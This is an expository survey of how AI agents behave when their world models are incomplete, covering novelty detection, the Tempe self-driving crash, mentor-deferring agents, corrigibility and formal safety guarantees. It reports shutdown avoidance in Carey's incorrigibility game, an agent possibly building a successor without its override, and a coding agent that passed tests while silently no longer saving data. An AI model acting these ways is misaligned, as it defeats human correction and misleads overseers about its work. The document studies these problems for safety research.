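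The difficulty is easiest to see when some familiar and unfamiliar inputs look the same. Suppose half of all onions have papery skins and half look plain, while every unfamiliar bulb looks plain. A robot that has trained only on onions has to decide whether to accept plain bulbs:

| Share of bulbs that are unfamiliar | Errors if it accepts plain bulbs | Errors if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% |
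| 60% | 60% | 20% |

The robot should accept plain bulbs in the first kitchen and reject them in the second. But its training photos show only onions, so the photos are the same for both kitchens, and a million more like them would not help it choose.

Learning how common unfamiliar bulbs are would not be enough for the robot. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar impossibility result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common they are. It also matters what the unfamiliar inputs look like, and the training data contain none of them.

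Detection can be unlearnable even if no unfamiliar input looks exactly like a familiar one. Fang and colleagues prove that, in this case, fully connected neural networks, a basic type, can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photos meet this condition, but more than $10^{7000}$ different colour photos are possible at just 32 by 32 pixels. Even when detection is learnable, it may require an impractical number of examples.

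The results are more encouraging if the designer can limit which unfamiliar inputs may appear. With a limited number of familiar datasets, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule performs close to the best possible on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input allowed for. This condition can hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, as with forks among onions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, under which several of the negative results become positive, but some cases remain unlearnable, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues conclude that one algorithm shouldn't be expected to work everywhere, so a designer has to state which novelties a detector is meant to find.

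### A detector for a different question

Li and colleagues object more directly to the usual detectors. A low softmax probability indicates that the classifier can't decide between the labels on its list, but the designer wants to know whether any of those labels fits the input. A photo that shows both an onion and a shallot can get a low probability even though both labels are on the list, while the daffodil bulb can get a high one because it looks clearly more like an onion than a shallot.

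Both kinds of mismatch occur in real data. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, contains many pictures that fit several labels. Li and colleagues tested whether detectors based on uncertainty could tell these pictures from unfamiliar images, and the detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6. When the unfamiliar images were photos of striped textures, the detectors did about as well as chance.

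Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data in the network's internal features, instead of using its output probabilities. But a network learns features that separate its training classes, and these may not separate those classes from new ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the distance detector's AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

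They also tested the usual remedies:

- **An "anything else" label.** One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it knew.
- **Several models, or a Bayesian one.** Disagreement between models shows that the data haven't yet settled which model is right. As familiar data accumulate, the models come to agree, even about inputs they should reject. In one experiment, a Bayesian classifier became worse at detection as its training set grew.
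- **Training the network to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes, which the network should have recognised.
- **Scale.** Larger models with more training data did better, but progress was slow on unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones. The largest model's features still left an error of more than 5%, even for a classifier trained on examples of both groups. Li and colleagues treat this as a floor for any detector that uses those features. That may be too strong, because the classifier could only draw a straight boundary.

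Modelling the familiar data directly and rejecting whatever is improbable can fail, and Li and colleagues show why with an example that uses a single measurement. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a detector based on rarity treats them alike. But if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, a value of 2 is about 7 times as likely to come from an unfamiliar input, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from a familiar one. The detector can't distinguish these two cases without some information about the unfamiliar inputs.

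Li and colleagues call the usual approach "a wholly misspecified enterprise", which goes further than their results require. A detector designed for the wrong question can still catch 40 of the 100 unfamiliar bulbs, which helps the robot if false alarms do little harm. Their argument does show that a lack of alarms isn't good evidence that nothing is unfamiliar. At the 95% setting, if 1% of bulbs are unfamiliar, a bulb that raises no alarm still has a 0.6% chance of being unfamiliar.

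### Errors the model is sure of

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about something whose class is on its list. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The paper calls any confident error of this kind an unknown unknown. Here "dog" is on the list, but the model leaves out the possibility that a dog could be white.

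People usually look for a model's errors by checking the predictions with the lowest confidence. This will not find the white dogs, because the model classifies them with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues search among the confident predictions instead. Their program groups inputs with similar features and similar confidence. A person labels one item from each group, and the program then selects items more often from groups where errors have been found, while still checking the others occasionally.

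Suppose a model has confidently labelled 1,000 photos "cat", but 50 of them show white dogs. A person has time to check 200 photos. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the dogs. If all the dogs are in one group of 100 photos, a search that soon concentrates on that group can find all 50.

In the main image experiment, the training data contained only black dogs and non-black cats. The program checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs more often than white cats, which the model already labelled correctly. It did better than checking photos at random or in order of uncertainty, and better than two methods that picked the photos least similar to the training data, even though it had no access to that data.

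The method requires errors to occur in clusters, because finding an isolated error gives no clue to the next. The available features must also distinguish the errors from the correct predictions. If the pictures were in black and white, for example, a brown dog and a black dog might end up in the same group. The person who checks the labels must also know the right answer, and a cook, for example, may not recognize a daffodil bulb.

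### When predictions stop matching the world

An agent that acts has another source of evidence, because it can compare what its model predicted with what happened. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) tests a planning agent on a crafting task and changes the rules in ways that its model doesn't cover:

| Change | What the agent's model lacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trees no longer yield rubber, but a new rubber tree does | a kind of object |
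| Breaking a tree now requires holding an axe | a precondition |
| The crafting table is on fire | a predicate for fire |
| "Break" has no effect, but a new action, "scrape plank", is available | an action, and the correct effect of an old one |

The agent's raw sensor data include whether the fire is on, but its planner has no predicate for this. A learning component that works from the sensor data can therefore use information that the planner can't express.

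The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on such changes through its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). The programme classified novelties by what was new: objects, other agents, actions, relations, interactions, the environment, goals or events. One of its agents was HYDRA, which *NovelGym* (2024) describes as a model-based system that uses a general-purpose planner to play the video game Angry Birds. *A domain-independent agent architecture for adaptive operation in evolving open worlds* (2023), by Shiwali Mohan and colleagues, describes HYDRA's design.

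HYDRA uses its model to predict the results of its actions and measures how far its observations differ from those predictions. If the difference is too large, it infers that the world has changed. It then searches for a change to the model, such as a different value for gravity, that would make the predictions fit the observations better. In reported tests on CartPole, a standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this method dealt with some novelties very quickly.

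This kind of repair can correct where the agent expects a shot to land without identifying which part of its model was wrong. In a simplified example, suppose the agent launches a bird at 20 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees, and its model has gravity at 10 m/s². On level ground, the model predicts a landing point 40 metres away, but the bird lands after 32. The agent can explain this by raising gravity to 12.5 or by lowering the launch speed to 17.9. Both changes give the same path at every angle, so the agent can hit a stationary target without knowing which is right. Only the predicted time in the air differs, at about 2.3 seconds with the higher gravity and 2.5 with the lower speed, which matters if the target moves.

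Suppose the real cause was a headwind that slowed the bird's forward motion by 2 m/s², and the model doesn't include wind. Either repair still fits the first shot perfectly. For a shot at 60 degrees, the repaired model predicts 27.7 metres, but the bird lands at 22.6. The agent can detect this error, but no value of gravity or launch speed will fit both shots. A designer can add wind to the list of possible repairs, but the list will still be closed.

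This kind of detection also works only where the model makes a prediction. If the robot's model never linked breakfast to the grandfather's dizziness, serving grapefruit would not contradict any of its predictions.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done.

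The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Pedestrians had no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, although the software could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

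Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using its past positions. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
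| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

In one respect, this software was more open than the robot's bulb classifier, because it had a label for things it didn't recognise. But it assumed that an object with no known goal was stationary, which is the same mistake as reading a blank cell as "no". Reclassifying her made matters worse, because each change of class deleted her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving whatever her label.

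The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The car was also designed not to brake hard if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The operator was supposed to step in, but she had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

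Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the car with this braking switched on avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

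The software's list of goals did not include crossing in the middle of a road, but Uber knew that people do this, so it was not an unknown unknown for the company. Uber's operators had met such pedestrians during tests, and their training covered them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two operators in each car. It had removed the one-second delay, and the car now braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The software could now treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's possible goal, and it kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object.

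Uber then simulated the crash with the new software. The software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This tested only the one case the developers already knew about. Adding a new goal for pedestrians helps only if the software recognises someone as a pedestrian, but keeping past positions should help with anything that moves, including things the software has no label for.

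## Choosing actions when the model may be incomplete

The software in the Tempe crash assumed that any object it couldn't identify was standing still. An agent needs a better rule for acting when its model may be incomplete, ideally one that works even if the agent has noticed nothing unusual. Researchers have proposed several such rules, but each still treats some part of the model as complete.

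### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst and sometimes hands a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that the designers already trust. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities of its models of the world, and of its models of the mentor, by Bayes' rule.
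2. It keeps the most probable world models, just enough of them for their total probability to exceed a chosen level $\beta$.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among those models. This figure is the pessimistic value.
4. It picks one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how much reward the mentor would get. If that exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

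The agent needs the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. Like the infra-Bayesian agent, it judges policies by their worst case, but it takes that worst case over individual models that it has ranked by probability.

Suppose the lunch robot's reward depends only on whether people finish their meals. The true model has probability 0.97 and predicts normal rewards after the robot serves grapefruit with the grandfather's medicine, because his illness doesn't affect the reward. A second model has probability 0.03 and is identical until the robot serves the grapefruit, after which it predicts zero reward forever. With $\beta = 0.95$, the robot keeps only the first model and may serve the grapefruit. With $\beta = 0.98$, it keeps both. Serving grapefruit then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the robot cooks something else or defers.

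Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem applies this idea to any event $E$ that has never happened. The two models agree until $E$ happens, so no earlier evidence can change their relative probability. If $w$ is the prior probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the second model's prior divided by $w$, then

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}$$

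With $w = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999. A designer can't calculate $c_E$ for a hazard that nobody has described, so the theorem shows that some level of pessimism is enough but not what that level is.

The guarantee covers unknown unknowns in the sense that nobody has to name $E$ or know that it is dangerous. But it holds only under three conditions, and the grapefruit example could violate any of them.

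The true environment has to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by including every model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, but this makes the agent far too slow to be practical. Cutting the list to a few hundred models would let the robot run, but might remove the model in which grapefruit ends all reward. Even the full list may leave out the real kitchen, because an exact model of the kitchen would have to contain the robot.

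The event must also be recognisable from the robot's record of actions and observations. If the camera labels grapefruit as oranges, and the robot has served oranges for years, serving grapefruit won't appear unprecedented in its record. Finally, the mentor has to avoid the event. A cook who doesn't know about the medicine may serve grapefruit, and after that the theorem no longer applies to serving grapefruit.

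The agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls towards zero. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

#### A simpler agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar guarantees from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent gives probability $q$ to a reward of $-L$ from now on, that value is at most

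$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times (-L) = 1 - (L+1)q$$

The mentor therefore takes over once $q$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.2% when $L$ is 999.

The agent's prior covers every environment that a program can simulate and favours short programs. If a short program can recognise an event $E$, the models in which $E$ is disastrous get a fairly high probability. To guarantee that the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does, $L$ must be at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit in $K(E)$ doubles both the required $L$ and the theorem's upper limit on how often the mentor has to take over for safety. With $L = 999$, a prior of 0.001 for the true environment and a discount factor of 0.9, that limit is about 69,000 steps on average, although the real number could be much lower.

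The main advance since 2020 is a result on how often an agent does worse than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter could prove only that their agent eventually matches its mentor. Ignoring constants, the new agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on about $T^{2/3}$ of its first $T$ steps, or 10,000 in a million. But nobody can compute the agent exactly, and the result still assumes that the true environment is in the agent's prior. The agent might also build a successor without the override, which the mentor may be unable to stop.

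A more practical safeguard would be to train a model to imitate a trusted person, then penalise the agent for departing from it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that such a penalty restricts the agent very little in unprecedented situations. After an event that has never occurred before, the imitation model assigns some probability to the person starting to pursue reward single-mindedly. If that probability is 1/1,000, an agent that does so incurs a total penalty of at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, however long it continues. The agent can therefore imitate the person until something new happens, then pursue reward with little penalty.

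### Treating the stated goal as evidence

In the grapefruit example, the robot's reward left out the grandfather's health. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account the setting the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. The robot assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that works well in the setting she designed it for:

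$$P(\text{stated reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto \exp(k \times \text{true reward earned in the design setting})$$

A higher $k$ means more trust in Alice's skill. Her setting had no lava, so any value for lava would have led to the same driving there. Her choice is therefore evidence about grass and dirt but not about lava.

Suppose a shortcut saves four steps, each with a reward of −1, but crosses two squares of lava. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or +10. The lava's expected value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut for an expected gain of 4. In the worst case, the shortcut loses 16, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round. Uncertainty about the goal protects the robot only if it is also averse to risk.

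In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 sensor readings for each square. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it still avoided most of the lava if Alice defined her reward directly on those readings. It did much worse if a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target and Alice defined her reward on those categories. The inference was harder in that case because the robot had to find weights that matched behaviour planned on the classified squares and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

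The true reward must also be among those the robot considers. If every reward it considered were a weighted sum of each square's red, green and blue values, for example, probably no choice of weights would express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists other things the method takes as known, including the rewards Alice could have chosen and how the robot would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect it will need to ask the designer about such cases.

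### Obeying people when the model of their wishes is wrong

A robot could leave these judgements to people and do as they say. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot with a correct model of them will do better on average than one that always obeys, because it can use past orders to work out what they want. The results change when the robot's list of what people care about is wrong.

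Suppose the lunch robot scores juices by a weighted sum of sweetness and price. Grapefruit juice is lowest on both, orange juice is highest on both, and apple juice is halfway between them. No choice of weights makes apple juice the only best option. The grandfather orders it because grapefruit is dangerous with his medicine and orange gives him heartburn. The robot has no feature for either reason, so it treats the order as a mistake and may bring him grapefruit juice.

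With a third feature, even an irrelevant one, some weights could make apple juice the best choice. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than they would have with constant obedience. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

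Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders, perhaps ten, and checks whether preferences fitted to each order alone would have led it to the same action. If the robot has the right features, they nearly always would, so repeated failures suggest that features are missing, in which case the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

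*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this test misses. If the robot's software stores both "serve apple juice" and "serve grapefruit juice" as "serve juice", the robot will predict every order correctly and pass the test, but it may then serve grapefruit juice every time.

#### When a robot has no reason to accept correction

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept being switched off, because the instruction is evidence that its plan is bad. Carey shows how a programming error can remove this reason. In one game, a robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and only the person knows whether conditions are good or bad. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a sign error:

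| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as calculated by the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. If conditions are good half the time, it loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. Perfect choices in all the other games would gain only 1.45. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because switching off is worth zero. A wrong prior has the same effect. If the robot assigns bad conditions zero probability, it can only interpret an instruction to stop as a mistake.

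If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told, the person can get an average of 0.9 per game. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can press the button, it will take that route. Giving the robot extra reward to make up for what it loses by stopping doesn't reliably solve this, because even a small benefit from avoiding the button is then enough to make the robot avoid it. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid, but leaves open how to build one.

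*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot that learns people's preferences will handle shutdown properly under four conditions. Two of these are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed. The lunch robot would not meet the second condition if the grandfather had read his medicine's leaflet and the robot hadn't.

### Asking when several options remain

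A robot can also ask before it acts. The rule for allergy records used the probability that the robot was wrong, but the probabilities language models give are often unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from examples with known answers.

A language model suggests four possible next steps for a robot, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps every option that reaches a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. To set the threshold, suppose the designers have 19 example situations and accept a 10% error rate. They note the probability that the model gave to the correct option in each example, and use the second-lowest as the threshold.

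If someone says "put the bowl in the microwave", the model might give the plastic bowl a score of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30. With a threshold of 0.15, the robot keeps both options, so it asks which bowl the person means.

The guarantee holds because, if the new situation is of the same kind as the 19 examples, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when we rank the correct options by the model's probabilities. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks in the bottom two, which has a 10% chance. The model's probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting this argument, though the robot will usually ask for help more often with a worse model. The argument requires the situations to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have come is equally likely. Ren and colleagues assume the slightly stronger condition that the situations are independent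 draws from one distribution. Neither condition holds if the robot moves to a home with different food, people and habits.

The guarantee also applies to the average error rate over all situations. If 1% of lunches involve a dangerous combination of food and medicine, the robot could get every one wrong and still meet a 10% error target.

In office kitchen tests with a target success rate of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose correctly in 62%. In a multi-step task with a target of 75%, it needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

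The fifth option works like a catch-all hypothesis, except that the examples show how well the model recognises when the option applies. If the fifth option is right and the robot asks, the person can supply the missing action. The robot still needs a complete description of the scene. If its camera misses a metal spoon in the plastic bowl, the robot may start the microwave without asking. Ren and colleagues also assume that people always answer correctly.

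#### Asking in unfamiliar states

Ren and colleagues' guarantee covers the share of tasks that the robot completes, so a spilled drink and a fire count equally as failures. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can make irreversible mistakes. Before each action, the agent checks whether its mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough state, and if not, it asks the mentor for help. In the two-button trap, which no learner could solve alone, a mentor can show the agent the right button.

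The number of questions per step and the agent's average shortfall per step compared with the mentor both provably approach zero over time, even with infinitely many states. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finitely many states. But the decline can be very slow. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that describes each state with one number would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps, and one that uses ten numbers would ask about 530,000.

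The agent needs a reliable measure of similarity, though not a model of the world. An action that is safe in one state has to be nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail. If the risk of cancer rose sharply for spots over 3 mm on an X-ray, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as alike. They answer that a better measure would place the two far apart, but the designer may not know that these sizes need to be separated. Li and colleagues' distance detector, for example, barely separated dogs from cats.

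### Side effects that the model omits

An agent can complete its task and still do damage that its model doesn't represent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives through puddles at full speed and splashes pedestrians, because its model covers travel time and collisions but not splashing pedestrians.

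In an earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent learns a penalty for side effects from people's feedback. It first works out how well it can do its main task, then looks for the policy with the lowest penalty whose loss in task performance stays within a set limit, called the slack. Suppose a car's fastest route takes 10 minutes and has a splashing penalty of 8, a second takes 12 minutes with a penalty of 2, and a third takes 20 minutes with no penalty. With a slack of 1 minute, the car takes the first route, and with a slack of 3 minutes it takes the second. They warn against using this method when side effects are dangerous, because it always puts the task first.

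Zhang, Durfee and Singh designed an agent to avoid side effects. It starts by assuming that it may not change anything unless it knows the change is acceptable. If no plan works under that restriction, it asks which things it may change. In a later version, the agent stops if it can't avoid side effects.

Most of these methods need the agent to represent whatever it might damage. If the car's model doesn't include puddles, the car can't distinguish wet days, when people complain about a street, from dry days, when they don't. When the agent's model lacks such a feature, people can change the agent's surroundings instead. If a robot dirties a rug by pushing boxes over it, someone can cover the rug.

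### What caution costs

Such caution can make agents less useful, and doing nothing can also cause harm. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move. Avoiding obstacles was the right goal, but the cars' software didn't account for the fact that edging forward could startle the birds. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors couldn't.

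Most of these agents hand over to a person instead of freezing, but this helps only if the person is available, attentive and better informed than the agent. In the Tempe crash, the operator wasn't watching the road. A mentor who takes over late may also face a situation they would never have got into themselves.

Another reply is that agents need less help as they learn. The theorems support this in the long run, but a household may stop using the robot long before then if it has to answer questions in nine out of ten trials.

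A better answer is to count waiting as an action with its own consequences. Suppose an unfamiliar dish has a 1% chance of causing an illness that counts as 100 units of harm, while missing lunch counts as 5. The expected harm from serving the dish is 1 unit, which is less than 5, so the robot should serve it. A robot that compared worst cases would weigh 100 against 5 and withhold the dish. A defender of pessimism can reply that a robot with an incomplete model has no good reason to trust the 1%. This reply is strong when the harm would be permanent and waiting would do little damage, as with the grapefruit. It is much weaker if the grandfather feels faint from low blood sugar and the only sweet drink in the house is one the robot has never served.

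The table lists what each method still assumes is complete and how people might notice that it isn't. A lack of warning signs is only weak evidence that nothing is missing, because a robot that mistakes grapefruit for oranges may show none until someone falls ill.

| Method | What it still takes as complete | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism with a mentor | the list of world models, and the observations needed to recognise a new event | something happens that every kept model made almost impossible |
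| Golden Handcuffs | the environments covered by the prior | safety takeovers continue far beyond the theorem's limit |
| Inverse reward design | the possible rewards, and the features that distinguish new things from old | the robot treats a new kind of terrain as an ordinary one |
| Obedience based on learned preferences | the list of things people care about | people give orders that no weighting of the features explains |
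| Hard-coded shutdown | the designers' list of ways to avoid the button | the robot takes detours that don't help with its task |
| Asking when several options remain | the description of the scene, and the kinds of situation in the examples | people correct the robot's unprompted choices more often than the target allows |
| Asking in unfamiliar states | the features used to measure similarity | the mentor acts very differently in states that the agent rates as alike |
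| Learned penalties for side effects | the features that determine when damage occurs | people give conflicting feedback about what looks to the agent like the same situation |

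## Arguing that an agent with an incomplete model is safe

Anyone who wants to use an agent with an incomplete model has to persuade others that what the model leaves out won't hurt anyone. The evidence is usually a proof or a record of tests, and both rest on assumptions about the world that neither can confirm.

### Two gaps that a proof leaves open

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer saved the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated each one when a test requested it.

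Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. This was a *requirement gap*, a difference between what people want and the stated requirements. The predictable test data created a *model gap*, a difference between the environment modeled in the tests and the one where the program will run. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both from an *evaluation gap*, in which the tests fail to catch a program breaking a stated requirement in a situation the model covers.

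The lunch robot could have all three. Suppose its stated requirement is never to serve people food they have a recorded allergy to, and its model of the household contains Ana, Ben and their grandfather:

| Gap | Example | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | the robot mixes up two plates when Ana and Ben swap seats, which the tests never tried | more tests, or a proof |
| Requirement | the requirement covers allergies but not food that reacts with medicine | advice from a pharmacist |
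| Model | a cousin joins the meal | observing real lunches |

A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every situation in the model, but it can't show that the requirement and the model were the right ones. If the designer adds the cousin to the model, the same question arises about the larger model. Asking people for a full list of requirements doesn't solve this either, because they often discover what they want only when something goes wrong. For example, a company may realise only after an agent has paid a four-figure refund that large refunds need human approval. An accurate model can also go out of date, as when a driver update leaves a program with less memory.

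Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for narrow, fixed tasks. An 8-bit adder has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a requirement can specify the right output for each pair and a proof can cover them all. This closes both gaps for the adder's arithmetic, but not for its speed or its behaviour when hot.

Even in mathematics, someone has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) describes a comparison of OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern fluid motion, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. In one place, the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so it proved a weaker result than the written argument.

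### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. Their proposal has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
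- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check against the other two.

They don't think testing alone can justify enough confidence. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

A safety guarantee is only as good as the world model it relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not harm anyone, with a world model that covers home layouts, household tasks and limits on the robot's behaviour. If the finished model contained nothing about food and medicine, the robot could be correctly proved safe under that model and still serve grapefruit to a grandfather whose medicine interacts with it. They note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

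They want the world model to *over-approximate* where feasible, which means allowing for more than can really happen. Suppose the robot carries a hot pan at 0.5 metres per second and takes a second to stop. Its designer assumes only that Ana moves at no more than 2 metres per second, without predicting where she will walk. If the robot starts to stop whenever she comes within 2.5 metres, it will be standing still before she can reach it, whatever path she takes. This assumption is much weaker than a detailed prediction, but it can still fail if Ben comes in on a skateboard. Another drawback is that the robot would hardly ever move in a small kitchen.

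### Can anyone model enough of the world?

In the 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to complete sets of formal rules. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where researchers still don't know what much of human RNA does.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety they can verify. Another commenter accepted this for a program's own behaviour. A proof can show, for instance, that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But it can't show that the program will never send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. Proving that would require a description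 of every system the program might affect.

Similarly, engineers could realistically prove that the robot never serves an item on a given list to a given person, but whether it ever makes anyone ill depends on facts about everyone who eats the food. Omohundro then described the narrower aim of building infrastructure that a specified class of attackers provably can't break.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, this bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000, so there is reason to approve an agent for short periods. However, the critics' objection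 is that nobody knows $\epsilon$.

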